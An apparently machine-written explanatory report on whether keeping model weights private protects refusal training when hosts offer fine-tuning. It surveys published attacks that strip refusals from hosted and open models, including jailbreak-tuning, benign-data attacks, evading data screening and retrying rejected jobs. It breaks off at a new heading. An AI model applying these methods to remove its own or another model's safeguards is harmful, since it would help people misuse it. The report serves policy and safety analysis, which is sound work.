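# Does keeping model weights private preserve safeguards when customers can fine-tune the model?

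## What are closed weights, safeguards and hosted fine-tuning?

A closed-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Customers send it text and get text back. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. This difference matters for safety because someone who has the weights can train the safeguards away, while someone who can only send messages has to get around them with clever prompts.

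Hosted fine-tuning falls between these two arrangements. A customer supplies data, the host trains the model further on it, and the changed weights never leave the host's machines. Customers ordinarily use this to give a chatbot a house style or teach it the vocabulary of a field such as medicine or finance. But since 2023 researchers have also used such services to remove refusals from closed-weight models, and it is no longer obvious how well private weights protect safeguards once customers can train the model.

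### Weights, and who holds them

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a prompt into a reply. Training on examples sets these numbers. Developers that keep the weights private offer the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which customers' software uses to send requests and receive answers.

Publishing a model's weights has three consequences, according to NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. First, people can customise the model in ways its developer never planned, with far less skill and computing power than training a new one takes. Second, the developer can no longer see what users do with the model or recall it. A download site can delete the files, but people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with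 no central operator. Third, users can run the model on their own hardware, which is useful to a hospital with confidential records and to anyone else who wants to keep their prompts private.

According to NTIA, users of closed models sometimes get past safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts written to get an answer the model would normally refuse) or by fine-tuning the model through an API. Some forms of release fall between open and closed, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers.

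### Two kinds of safeguard

A model that has only had its first training, on a huge body of text, has no particular tendency to refuse requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the raw version of Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, gave harmful answers to about 69% of 330 harmful instructions. The chat version, which Meta had trained further, gave none. Much of that difference comes from refusal training, in which developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. The resulting safeguard is part of the weights, so copying the weights copies it too, and anything that changes the weights can change it.

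*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes refusal-based safeguards from ignorance-based ones, which aim to leave the model without dangerous knowledge. To defeat an ignorance-based safeguard, an attacker would have to teach the model the missing material, which is harder than getting it to output what it has already learned. Attacks on hosted fine-tuning have mostly targeted refusals.

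External safeguards are separate from the model and include screening of training data, classifiers that check prompts and answers, usage logs, and account bans. Developers add them to refusal training because no single layer is reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth and justifies it with tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

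Fine-tuning directly changes only the model's weights. It can stop the model from refusing requests, but it does not change the classifier that checks the model's output, which is a separate program with its own weights. If an attacker removes every refusal from a closed-weight model, the provider may therefore still filter the output and keep a log. An open-weight model lacks this protection because whoever runs it can switch off any filter that came with it.

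### A hosted fine-tuning job, step by step

The customer begins by uploading a file of examples through the fine-tuning API, the interface for requesting this training. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with fifty, according to its customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. The customer also picks the model and the training method, and may adjust a few hyperparameters, or training settings. In OpenAI's interface, these include the batch size (how many examples go into each update), a multiplier on the learning rate (how big each update is) and the number of passes over the data.

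Next, the host may screen the data. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how software checks the uploaded examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the software finds material above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job.

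Training then runs on the host's machines. Customers have a choice of three main methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with the answers the customer wants, so that it becomes more likely to produce answers like them.
- Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. In OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, one setting controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour while it learns the customer's preferences.
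- Reinforcement fine-tuning has the model produce its own answers, which a grader scores, and training pushes it towards the answers that score well. Microsoft recommends it for subjects such as mathematics and chemistry, where experts would agree on what is correct.

Any of these can update all of the weights. A cheaper technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), instead freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices that combine with them when the model runs, as the AI vendor Seekr explains in *Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)*.

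After training, the host may test the tuned model before the customer can use it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks it if too many replies are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI checks thirteen categories, including advice on illicit acts and instructions for self-harm, and blocks a model that fails too often in any one of them. Both companies tell the customer which categories caused the failure, and the customer can use that information to repair a dataset or to work out which part of the filter to evade.

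A tuned model that passes is then available through the API like any other model, but the customer never receives its weights. On Microsoft's service, nobody can download the tuned model, and only the customer who ordered it can use it. A tuned model also lasts only as long as the host keeps its base model running. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new users in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027, but it is letting existing tuned models run until it retires their base models.

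*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes this customer as uploading data and observing outputs. Unlike someone who holds the weights, the customer cannot read them, edit them by hand or interfere with the model's internal computations. The host can also use defences that the publisher of an open-weight model cannot. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that constrain the training run, or repair the model after it, only work where one party controls the whole process.

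### Why a little training undoes refusals

A few dozen fine-tuning examples can undo months of a developer's safety work. The usual explanation is that refusal training changes much less of the model than its effect on behaviour suggests.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that includes refusal training. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it a false statement (that Seattle is in France) and a matching true one (that Paris is in France). They then copied parts of the model's internal state from the true case into the false one until the model classified the false statement as true. The parts that caused this change were nearly the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in the Llama models, but the internal pattern that drives refusals changed. Post-training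 had added a new response without moving the stored facts.

Qi and colleagues found that refusal depends mostly on the opening words of a reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, each depending on those before it, so a reply that starts as a refusal tends to continue as one. When they made the base Llama-2-7B model, which had no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. Conversely, chat models that almost never complied with harmful requests did so more than half the time when the researchers supplied the first several tokens of a harmful answer.

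The arithmetic of fine-tuning bears hardest on exactly those opening words. For a prompt x and a desired answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which adds up how improbable each token of the desired answer is under the current model. A model with refusal training gives a very low probability to a compliant first word. Later words are far less improbable, since by then the answer is already under way. The loss is therefore concentrated at the start, and so are the changes that training makes. In Qi and colleagues' test on the Llama chat model, six updates were enough to remove most refusals.

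Stock phrasing makes refusals more fragile, because a reply that hardly depends on the question is easy to learn and easy to overwrite. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of one Llama model's replies to harmful instructions opened with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening among its replies to ordinary instructions appeared in about 1% of them. They then trained a model to give a fixed refusal and, separately, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. It learned both equally fast, within about 100 training steps. Refusals that explained the particular harm survived later training better, but models that had learned them still gave harmful answers to between 59% and 70% of test prompts after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

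That last result involved no attacker, and Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They took a Llama model that had given no unsafe answers on their benchmark and fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary examples, after which it gave unsafe answers 86% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this a failure of routing, because the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer used that distinction to determine its reply. In a related Llama model, copying the final layer's internal state from the original version into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing, and ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero.

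How much knowledge survives depends on how the training is done. When Guo and colleagues updated every weight, that Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 66% to 52%, while a Qwen model lost only about three points. LoRA did less damage to both safeguards and knowledge at first, and after 100 examples the Llama model gave unsafe answers about a quarter of the time. After 5,000 examples it did so 59% of the time, but its MMLU score had fallen by only two points. That result is more useful to an attacker, since a model that complies with a harmful request is not much help if it has lost the chemistry needed to answer it.

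All of these measurements come from small open-weight models, because outsiders cannot look inside closed ones, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models behave the same way. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) collects varied evidence that refusal depends on a small part of the network, with studies tracing it to 50 attention heads (components that carry information between words), 5% of neurons and even a single neuron. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that such findings do not prove that safety as a whole is an add-on filter or that post-training changes only style. That seems right, but an attacker only needs to remove refusals while keeping most of the model's ability.

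### The safety gap

In this report, the safety gap is how much better safeguards hold on closed-weight models than on open-weight ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The gap as defined in this report has four parts.

The first part of the gap is how easily someone can remove the refusals. A person with the weights can try any method, as often as they like, and nobody will screen the data. A customer of a fine-tuning API can use only a few methods and settings, and their training examples have to pass the host's screening. If the customer can still remove the refusals with a modest dataset, this part of the gap is small.

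The second part is the model's capability. An attacker gains little by removing the refusals from a weak model. Dombrowski and colleagues' work supports this. They found that, across open-weight models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, dangerous capability after the safeguards were removed increased with model size. So it matters which models a host offers for fine-tuning and how they compare with the best models anyone can download.

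The third part is monitoring. Every prompt to a tuned closed-weight model passes through the host's machines, where the host can filter it, log it and link it to a paying account, though the host may not actually check. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer can't see their prompts.

The fourth part is whether anyone can withdraw access. A host that discovers a harmful fine-tuning attack (fine-tuning done to remove safeguards) can delete the tuned model and close the account, but it cannot take back answers the attacker has already saved. The publisher of an open-weight model can fix the next version, but it cannot delete copies of the old one that people have already downloaded.

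## Why were private weights expected to preserve safeguards, and who disputed it?

Developers were keeping weights private on safety grounds years before anyone showed that customers could train a hosted model's refusals away. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 without publishing the weights. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, smaller firms could not have run so large a model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse. OpenAI (2020) wrote that release through an API felt "inherently safer" than open release, because it could adjust access if the model turned out to have harmful uses. Customers had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed each product they built on GPT-3 before it went live. In the same announcement, OpenAI said customers could train the model on their own examples, but the precautions it listed did not cover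 that training.

### Two kinds of control

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this practice and proposed a theory of it. Structured access means letting people use an AI system under controls, without giving them what they would need to make an altered copy. Shevlane compared it to laboratories that print DNA to order. These laboratories keep the printer and screen each order, because a customer could in theory use the DNA to make a weapon.

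At the time, most discussion of the subject was about which research outputs developers should publish. Shevlane thought selective publication was a poor way to control a model, because people can use the same information for good or bad ends. Microsoft researchers had tried it with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Only users who found a substitute online could use the model, and they could use it without restriction.

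Shevlane divided the controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what, and a developer can build them into the model or into the procedures around it. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building their own version of it, to escape the use controls. Refusal training is a use control inside the model, so without some control on modification, users can remove it by retraining the model.

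Shevlane expected cloud hosting to provide both kinds of safeguard, controls on use and protection against modification. OpenAI already sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it judged case by case (social media posts). It could watch for violations, block offenders and change the rules later. Protecting the model against modification was even simpler, because users had no copy to modify. Developers who put a model on users' own machines faced "an uphill struggle". They could try technical defenses, such as making a network so sensitive that any change to its weights ruins it, but they could not monitor what users did.

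### Authorised and unauthorised changes

Shevlane thought a host could let users make "authorized (but not unauthorized) modifications" to a model without giving them direct access to it. OpenAI was then planning to offer fine-tuning of GPT-3, and Shevlane suggested that the developer vet proposed changes on safety and ethical grounds. He wanted hosts to allow more modifications where it was safe, because this would give customers some of the freedom to adapt software that open source provides.

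Private weights fully protect refusals against fine-tuning as long as no outsider can order a training run. Once customers can order one, the protection depends on how well the host's vetting recognises orders that would remove safeguards. This is harder than screening DNA orders, where the screener can inspect the sequence the customer will receive. A fine-tuning customer sends a file of examples and gets a changed model, and the change may be hard to predict from the file. Guo and colleagues' small Llama model, for instance, became unsafe after training on 100 ordinary examples.

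OpenAI nevertheless promised to vet customers' training data when it opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, in August 2023. In *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, it said it would "preserve the default model's safety features" by running the data through two moderation systems, one of which used GPT-4.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model unobserved, they wrote, whereas the owner of an API can inspect the training data. They also noted that users could disable the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code. They expected safeguards to be "much more difficult to bypass" if users could access a model only through an API.

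These writers' view of open weights has held up. According to *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), safety training "does not effectively prevent model misuse" once a developer releases the weights. Critics of the case for private weights accept this but dispute that a host's screening makes a closed-weight model much safer. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) had already qualified this belief in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, writing that people who download a model escape an API's filters, but that those filters "may be easy to circumvent".

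### The Stanford brief

Chan and colleagues took that remark from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). In that paper, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. At OpenAI's launch price, 20 cents bought 25,000 tokens of training.

Three months later the same seven people wrote a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), while policymakers were considering export controls and other limits on open models. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) advised policymakers to worry less about whether a model is open or closed and more about what people do with it. They supported this advice with three claims of quite different strength, but didn't distinguish the stronger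 claims from the weaker ones.

The researchers wrote that getting around a model's safeguards is "just as easy and affordable" for closed models as for open ones. Their experiment supports this for the models they tested, since fine-tuning on ten examples got around the safeguards of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model. OpenAI was screening training data at the time but did not stop the jobs. A second set of ten examples also worked, although it contained nothing overtly harmful. This is a bigger problem for Shevlane's scheme, because even a stricter filter for harmful text would have let the second set through. However, the safeguards in this claim are refusals, and the researchers did not test whether OpenAI would have noticed a customer who went on to use the tuned model for crime.

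They also claimed that fine-tuning APIs make the risk of closed models "closer" or "much closer" to that of open ones or, near the end of the brief, "similar" to it. But refusals are only one part of the safety gap between closed and open models. The experiment supports "closer", because a safeguard that used to hold no longer does, but it provides no evidence about monitoring and withdrawal of access, which "similar" would need.

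Henderson and colleagues used their boldest wording in the policy discussion, where they wrote that customers can fine-tune most closed models "just like open models, resulting in the same risks". This claim is much stronger than the evidence supports. It is also hard to reconcile with a possible remedy they list, filtering a model's output before users see it, which only a host can enforce.

Henderson and colleagues partly conceded the point. They thought open and closed models stood on "a relatively even playing field" for the moment, but that closed ones might be easier to defend in future. That defense would reduce privacy, since companies might have to use automated tools to inspect all customer data, including confidential files from honest customers such as hospitals or law firms. OpenAI was already inspecting training data when the researchers ran their attack, but its inspection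 had little success.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues were more careful in their original paper. They wrote that closed models "have more options for mitigations" and that the providers of these models have far more control over training. They reasonably concluded from their results that fine-tuning APIs bring open and closed models closer in risk, and that in many cases an attacker may still be able to turn a hosted model to harmful use.

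### The "evil twin"

Another objection is that refusals never did much to stop determined attackers, whether or not the weights were private. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, argued that refusal training protects ordinary users from offensive output and discourages casual misuse. A scammer or terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to fine-tune the refusals out of an open model and, they noted, recent research suggested that this worked on closed models too. On this view, little protection is lost when an attacker uses hosted fine-tuning to remove refusals. Narayanan and colleagues still saw value in hosting, because a company that runs a product can scan for known attack strings, read its logs and block offenders. Their argument is most convincing for scams and disinformation, which, as they pointed out,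 do not require the best model available, and is weaker for tasks that only the best closed models can do.

The AI safety research organisation FAR.AI reached a more alarming conclusion in *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), which warned that a bad actor could create a model's "evil twin", just as capable but with no ethical or legal limits. The researchers had used fine-tuning to remove nearly all refusals from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune, and from an open-weight model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning*, was out by July 2025. It advised companies and policymakers that, until someone finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning, they should view releasing any fine-tunable model as "simultaneously releasing its evil twin", usable for any malicious purpose within its abilities.

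Murphy and colleagues wanted developers to judge the risk of every fine-tunable model, open or closed, as if it would help with any request. Developers would measure what the model can do before and after safety training, and try fine-tuning attacks on it. This is a sound rule for testing, since a developer that trusts refusals may badly underestimate what its model could do for a malicious user.

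The phrase obscures a difference in who controls the twin. Anyone can make and keep the twin of an open-weight model, but an attacker has to create the twin of a hosted model through the host, which can filter its answers or delete it. Murphy and colleagues acknowledged that "a simple output filter" would have protected the closed models against the attacks they used, and they criticised the companies for not applying one. They added that nobody knew how to guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks. Their results therefore show that three companies were leaving a defence unused, a serious failing that the companies could correct, whereas publishers of open weights do not have that option.

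### The dispute since then

Defenders of private weights have continued to make their case despite these attacks, partly because they have in mind more than refusals. In March 2024, less than three months after the Stanford brief, OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. The incident is good evidence for the value of monitoring, but it doesn't show whether refusals survive fine-tuning. OpenAI treated malicious fine-tuning as something to test for before a developer publishes weights, and did not mention that its own customers could fine-tune closed models.

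According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are "much easier to remove for open-weight models". This claim and the Stanford brief can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they cover different safeguards. Those in the 2026 report include protective code around the model, which someone with the weights can delete but a customer of a hosted service cannot reach. Henderson and colleagues compared refusals, which fine-tuning can remove whether the weights are open or private.

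Cost is a less reliable argument for private weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, attackers can strip safeguards from closed models too, but doing so is "far cheaper and irreversible" once the weights are public. It is certainly irreversible, but the reported prices do not show that it is cheaper. The same paper gives a cost of under $200 for removing safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model, while Qi, Zeng and colleagues paid OpenAI less than 20 cents to strip safeguards from a hosted model. The two jobs used different models and methods, so they don't show that the hosted route is cheaper either. A fair comparison would also count the attacker's time, rejected jobs and closed accounts.

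Critics of restrictions on open weights still rely on the GPT-3.5 result. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cited it to argue that such restrictions leave "the more fundamental vulnerability untouched", because the risk extends to every model whose provider offers fine-tuning. He would prefer governments to build controls into computing hardware. But a company can end this vulnerability in its own closed models by withdrawing fine-tuning, as OpenAI began to do a month after Gomes's paper.

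### Three versions of the claim

Much of this disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. They are easier to test apart:

1. The weak version is that customers can remove refusals from a closed-weight model through hosted fine-tuning about as cheaply as from an open-weight one. To support it, researchers need to carry out attacks on real services with the host's screening switched on. The tuned model has to comply with harmful requests that were not in its training data, and it has to keep enough of its ability for the answers to be useful. The cost should include failed attempts. Because hosts change their filters and their products, a success on one service in one year may not hold for another service or a later year.

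2. The middle version is that hosted fine-tuning brings the risk of a closed-weight model closer to that of an open-weight one, while leaving a difference. Any successful attack is enough to establish "closer", so the useful question is how much closer. Answering it takes evidence about what the host still controls: whether limits on training methods slow attackers down, how often filters and logs catch them, and how quickly the host acts when they do.

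3. The strong version is that a closed-weight model which customers can fine-tune carries the same risk as an open-weight model of equal capability. Its supporters have to show that the host's remaining powers make no practical difference. An attacker would have to get harmful answers past any output filter, avoid being identified, and obtain everything needed before the host deletes the tuned model. If hosts can reliably stop even one serious kind of misuse that they could not stop after publishing the weights, the strong version is false.

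## What can an attacker do through a fine-tuning API?

Hosts differ in how much control over training they give their customers. An ordinary fine-tuning API, such as the one OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* describes, takes a file of examples and a few settings. A low-level training API gives customers control of the training procedure itself. Customers of Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a service for researchers and developers, write their own training loop and loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) on an ordinary computer, and the company runs the calculation on its graphics chips. The table below compares both kinds of API with prompting alone and with downloaded weights.

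| Power | Prompting only | Ordinary fine-tuning API | Low-level training API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the training data | No | Yes, if it passes the host's screening | Yes, if it passes any screening | Yes |
| Change the weights | No | Yes, but only by training | Yes, but only by training | Yes, by any method |
| Set hyperparameters | No | A few, within limits | Nearly all, and the loss function too | All |
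| Take unlimited training steps | No | Not in one job, but customers can chain jobs | Yes, while the customer keeps paying | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Edit the model's internals | No | No | Only if the host allows downloads | Yes |
| Use the model unwatched | No | No | Only if the host allows downloads | Yes |
| Keep and share a copy | No | No | Only if the host allows downloads | Yes |

Thinking Machines lets customers download the weights they train. This exposes little, because it trains only open-weight models, whose original weights are already public. A developer could sell the same control over a closed-weight model and keep the trained weights on its own servers. Its customers would then have the first four powers in the table but none of the last three.

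The limit on training steps in an ordinary API hardly restrains a customer who only wants the model to stop refusing, though it may hinder one trying to teach it a large new subject. OpenAI caps a job at 50 passes over the data, but even the smallest file it accepts, with ten examples, allows 500 updates if the customer sets the batch size to one. Qi, Panda and colleagues needed six updates to remove most refusals from a small Llama chat model. According to OpenAI's guide, a customer who wants more training can also start a new job from a model they have already tuned.

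### Choosing the training data

Li and colleagues found that research on fine-tuning attacks most often assumes an attacker who can slip malicious examples into the training data. A malicious customer has more control than that, because they write the whole training file and so decide what counts as a good answer. They only need the host to accept the file.

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo for under 20 cents with a file of only ten examples, each a harmful request paired with a compliant answer. The training made five passes over the examples, and the number of passes was the only setting customers could change at the time. The researchers then gave the model 330 harmful instructions that did not overlap with the training examples and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the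 small Llama 2 chat model, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% after training on ten examples and to about 80% after fifty.

After fine-tuning on ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the hosted model, lost more of its refusals than Llama, the downloadable one. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI chose the remaining settings for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the researchers chose them for Llama. Still, the API's restrictions gave GPT-3.5 Turbo no visible protection.

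The tuned models also complied with requests on subjects that were not in the training file. Henderson and colleagues concluded that this kind of fine-tuning exposes what the model could already do rather than adding new bad behaviour. An attacker therefore does not need to know the answer to the question they eventually want to ask, or reveal that question to the host in the training data. For example, a person who wants help with a weapon can submit examples about something much less alarming.

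Hosts improved their screening after 2023. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy and colleagues found that the earlier published attacks no longer worked against then-current services. The researchers got around the newer screening by other means.

### A change that lasts

A jailbreak prompt has to work again in every conversation, and it often makes the answers worse. Murphy and colleagues cite an evaluation of 38 jailbreaks in which only two had real success while keeping the model reasonably competent, and even those two reduced its ability somewhat. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new behaviour persists in every later conversation. However, the strongest attacks in *Jailbreak-Tuning* train the model to respond to a particular cue, which the attacker has to include in each request. The cue works far more reliably on the fine-tuned model than it would on the original.

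Some fixes to a public model also don't carry over to a customer's tuned version. If a developer learns of a popular jailbreak, it can train its public model to resist it, but that training does not update the tuned model's separate weights. The host would have to retrain or delete the tuned model, or filter its output. If the host doesn't notice a problem, the tuned model can stay available for a long time. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could first make in August 2023.

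The lasting change seems to be quite narrow. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that after harmful fine-tuning of open-weight models, a simple classifier applied to their internal state could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones without being retrained. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' view that such models recognise a harmful request but no longer act on that recognition. A host could in principle use the same signal to catch misuse, though the paper leaves open whether anyone can build a defence on it. All of its attacks used supervised fine-tuning and the same collection of harmful examples, so other methods may do different damage.

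### Trying again

Few attackers will succeed with their first training file, but an ordinary API makes it easy to try again. OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model after each of the last three passes through the training data, so an attacker can pick the best of several versions from one job. Murphy and colleagues needed ten minutes of engineering time, and less than an hour in total including computation, to produce a version of GPT-4.1 that would help with anything.

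When Murphy and colleagues trained an Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon blocked the first kind of file they tried but accepted a different kind. In their interim report of February 2025, they reviewed more than thirty versions of the attack. Models had answered even the most frequently refused test request seven times, and the next most refused fifteen times. An attacker who can keep trying therefore doesn't need a method that works every time. Murphy and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry in which the host has to block every route while the attacker needs only one.

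Repeated attempts carry a risk that the experiments did not measure, because each rejected file gives the host evidence about the account that sent it. Researchers who plan to publish have less to fear from a ban than criminals do. A banned customer could once have opened another account, but that no longer works at OpenAI, which has closed fine-tuning to new users. Since 2 July 2026 OpenAI has also refused jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, so an attacker who loses an account needs one that belongs to an active existing customer.

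### A large model without the hardware

The host also supplies the machines, so a fine-tuning customer needs neither the chips for training a large model nor the skill to make them work together. Murphy and colleagues used H100s, expensive data-centre chips made by Nvidia, for their tests on open-weight models of about eight billion parameters. Training the largest models takes many such chips.

This is not a strong argument against hosted fine-tuning of closed-weight models, because people can also fine-tune open-weight models without finding their own hardware. Thinking Machines offers to train open-weight models of more than a trillion parameters for customers whose own computer has no graphics chip. An attacker who chooses a closed-weight model therefore gains only the capabilities that the best open-weight model lacks.

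Hosts limit this gain by choosing which models customers can fine-tune. For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's guide lists only the three sizes of GPT-4.1, in versions dated April 2025. It does not list GPT-5 or any of the several successors OpenAI has since released. Anthropic's strongest fine-tunable model in early 2025 was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude 3 family.

### Attacks on three companies' models

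*Jailbreak-Tuning*, from July 2025, tested the combined effect of these powers on commercial services. The researchers attacked four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), two Google models (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which they fine-tuned through Amazon's service. They ran fewer tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were too expensive to test in full. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but Google did not.

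The researchers compared several attacks, using 100 harmful examples and three passes over the data in each main experiment. In the simplest attack, they trained the model on harmful requests with compliant answers. In jailbreak-tuning, the training examples also contained a jailbreak or some other cue, which the researchers repeated when they prompted the tuned model. They wanted to know whether training a model to comply with a particular jailbreak would do more damage than training it on harmful answers alone.

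StrongREJECT, the test used to measure the damage, has 60 harmful requests in six categories. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, decides whether each answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale. The combined score runs from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1. A model can score 0.8 by answering every request somewhat vaguely, so the score is not the share of requests it answered.

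Before tuning, the models refused almost everything, and the highest score in the interim tests was 0.06, for Gemini. After the most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning, every model in the main experiments scored roughly 0.8 or more, close to the maximum. Plain training on harmful examples did less, raising GPT-4o's score only to about 0.35. Both methods used the same number of harmful examples, so a host can't judge how dangerous a file is by counting them. The researchers also tested a range of training settings on two small open-weight models and found that as few as ten harmful examples could remove nearly all refusals.

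In several cases the newer model was more vulnerable. For instance, fine-tuning removed refusals more easily from Gemini 2.0 Flash than from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the result counts against the hope that refusals would become harder to remove as the companies improved their safety training.

A fine-tuning job on a closed-weight model cost about $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. The price was about 250 times what Qi, Zeng and colleagues paid in 2023, but it is still trivial for a criminal group. These figures are for one job, so an attacker whose files the host keeps rejecting would need more resources, mostly time.

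#### Compared with prompting alone

An attacker who can get the same answers from a clever prompt has no reason to pay for fine-tuning. To check whether prompts alone were enough, Murphy and colleagues tried their own jailbreaks on untuned models, where most had a limited effect. They also tried three well-known methods from other research groups, one of them in four versions. With these methods, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.6 and the other models below 0.5.

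The gap is large, but the comparison probably overstates fine-tuning's advantage. Murphy and colleagues ran each method that doesn't use fine-tuning only once per request. The inventors of two of those methods recommend making many attempts and counting a success if any of them works, and one of the two works entirely by repetition. An attacker who had only a chat window but kept trying would do better than these scores suggest. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that repeated attempts might also help someone using a fine-tuned model. No one has yet compared the two approaches with the same number of attempts.

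They also found that the jailbreaks that worked best as prompts tended to do the most damage when used in training. If that holds up, an attacker could search for a good jailbreak cheaply by prompting and pay for fine-tuning only once. A developer could search the same way for the attacks it most needs to train against. The researchers warn that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that worked well as prompts alone.

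#### Whether the models stayed capable

Fine-tuning can damage a model's knowledge along with its refusals, as it did in some of Guo and colleagues' experiments. To check for this, Murphy and colleagues gave the four OpenAI models 570 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, with ten from each of its 57 subjects. Three of the models did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, but GPT-4.1 mini's score fell after every kind of fine-tuning they tried, including the plain kind.

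The claim that a tuned model is an "evil twin", as capable as the original, depends heavily on this check. The results support the claim for three of four models, all from one company, on multiple-choice questions. Murphy and colleagues reasonably suggest that different settings might have preserved GPT-4.1 mini's ability. They did not report the same test for the Google and Anthropic models, so the main evidence that those models kept their ability is that their answers looked good.

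Even so, these experiments meet most of the conditions for the weak version of the case against private weights. They ran on real services, with the host's screening on wherever it existed, and the test requests came from a different collection than the training examples. It is less clear whether hosted attacks are as cheap as attacks on open weights. The open-weight jobs took 15 minutes on average, but on much smaller models.

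#### A further test in 2026

The attacks still worked on OpenAI's service the following spring. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o and the three GPT-4.1 models with ten-example jobs that cost between $0.10 and $1.70. The tuned models gave harmful answers to between 55% and 82% of test requests, compared with roughly 6% to 12% before tuning. At the time, these four were the only models for which OpenAI documented the training method used in the attack. Murphy and colleagues had already tested three of them, so the result shows that the weakness persisted and that jobs could cost far less than $50. It provides no evidence about the models OpenAI released later, because none of the four was newer than GPT-4.1.

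### What a harmfulness score leaves out

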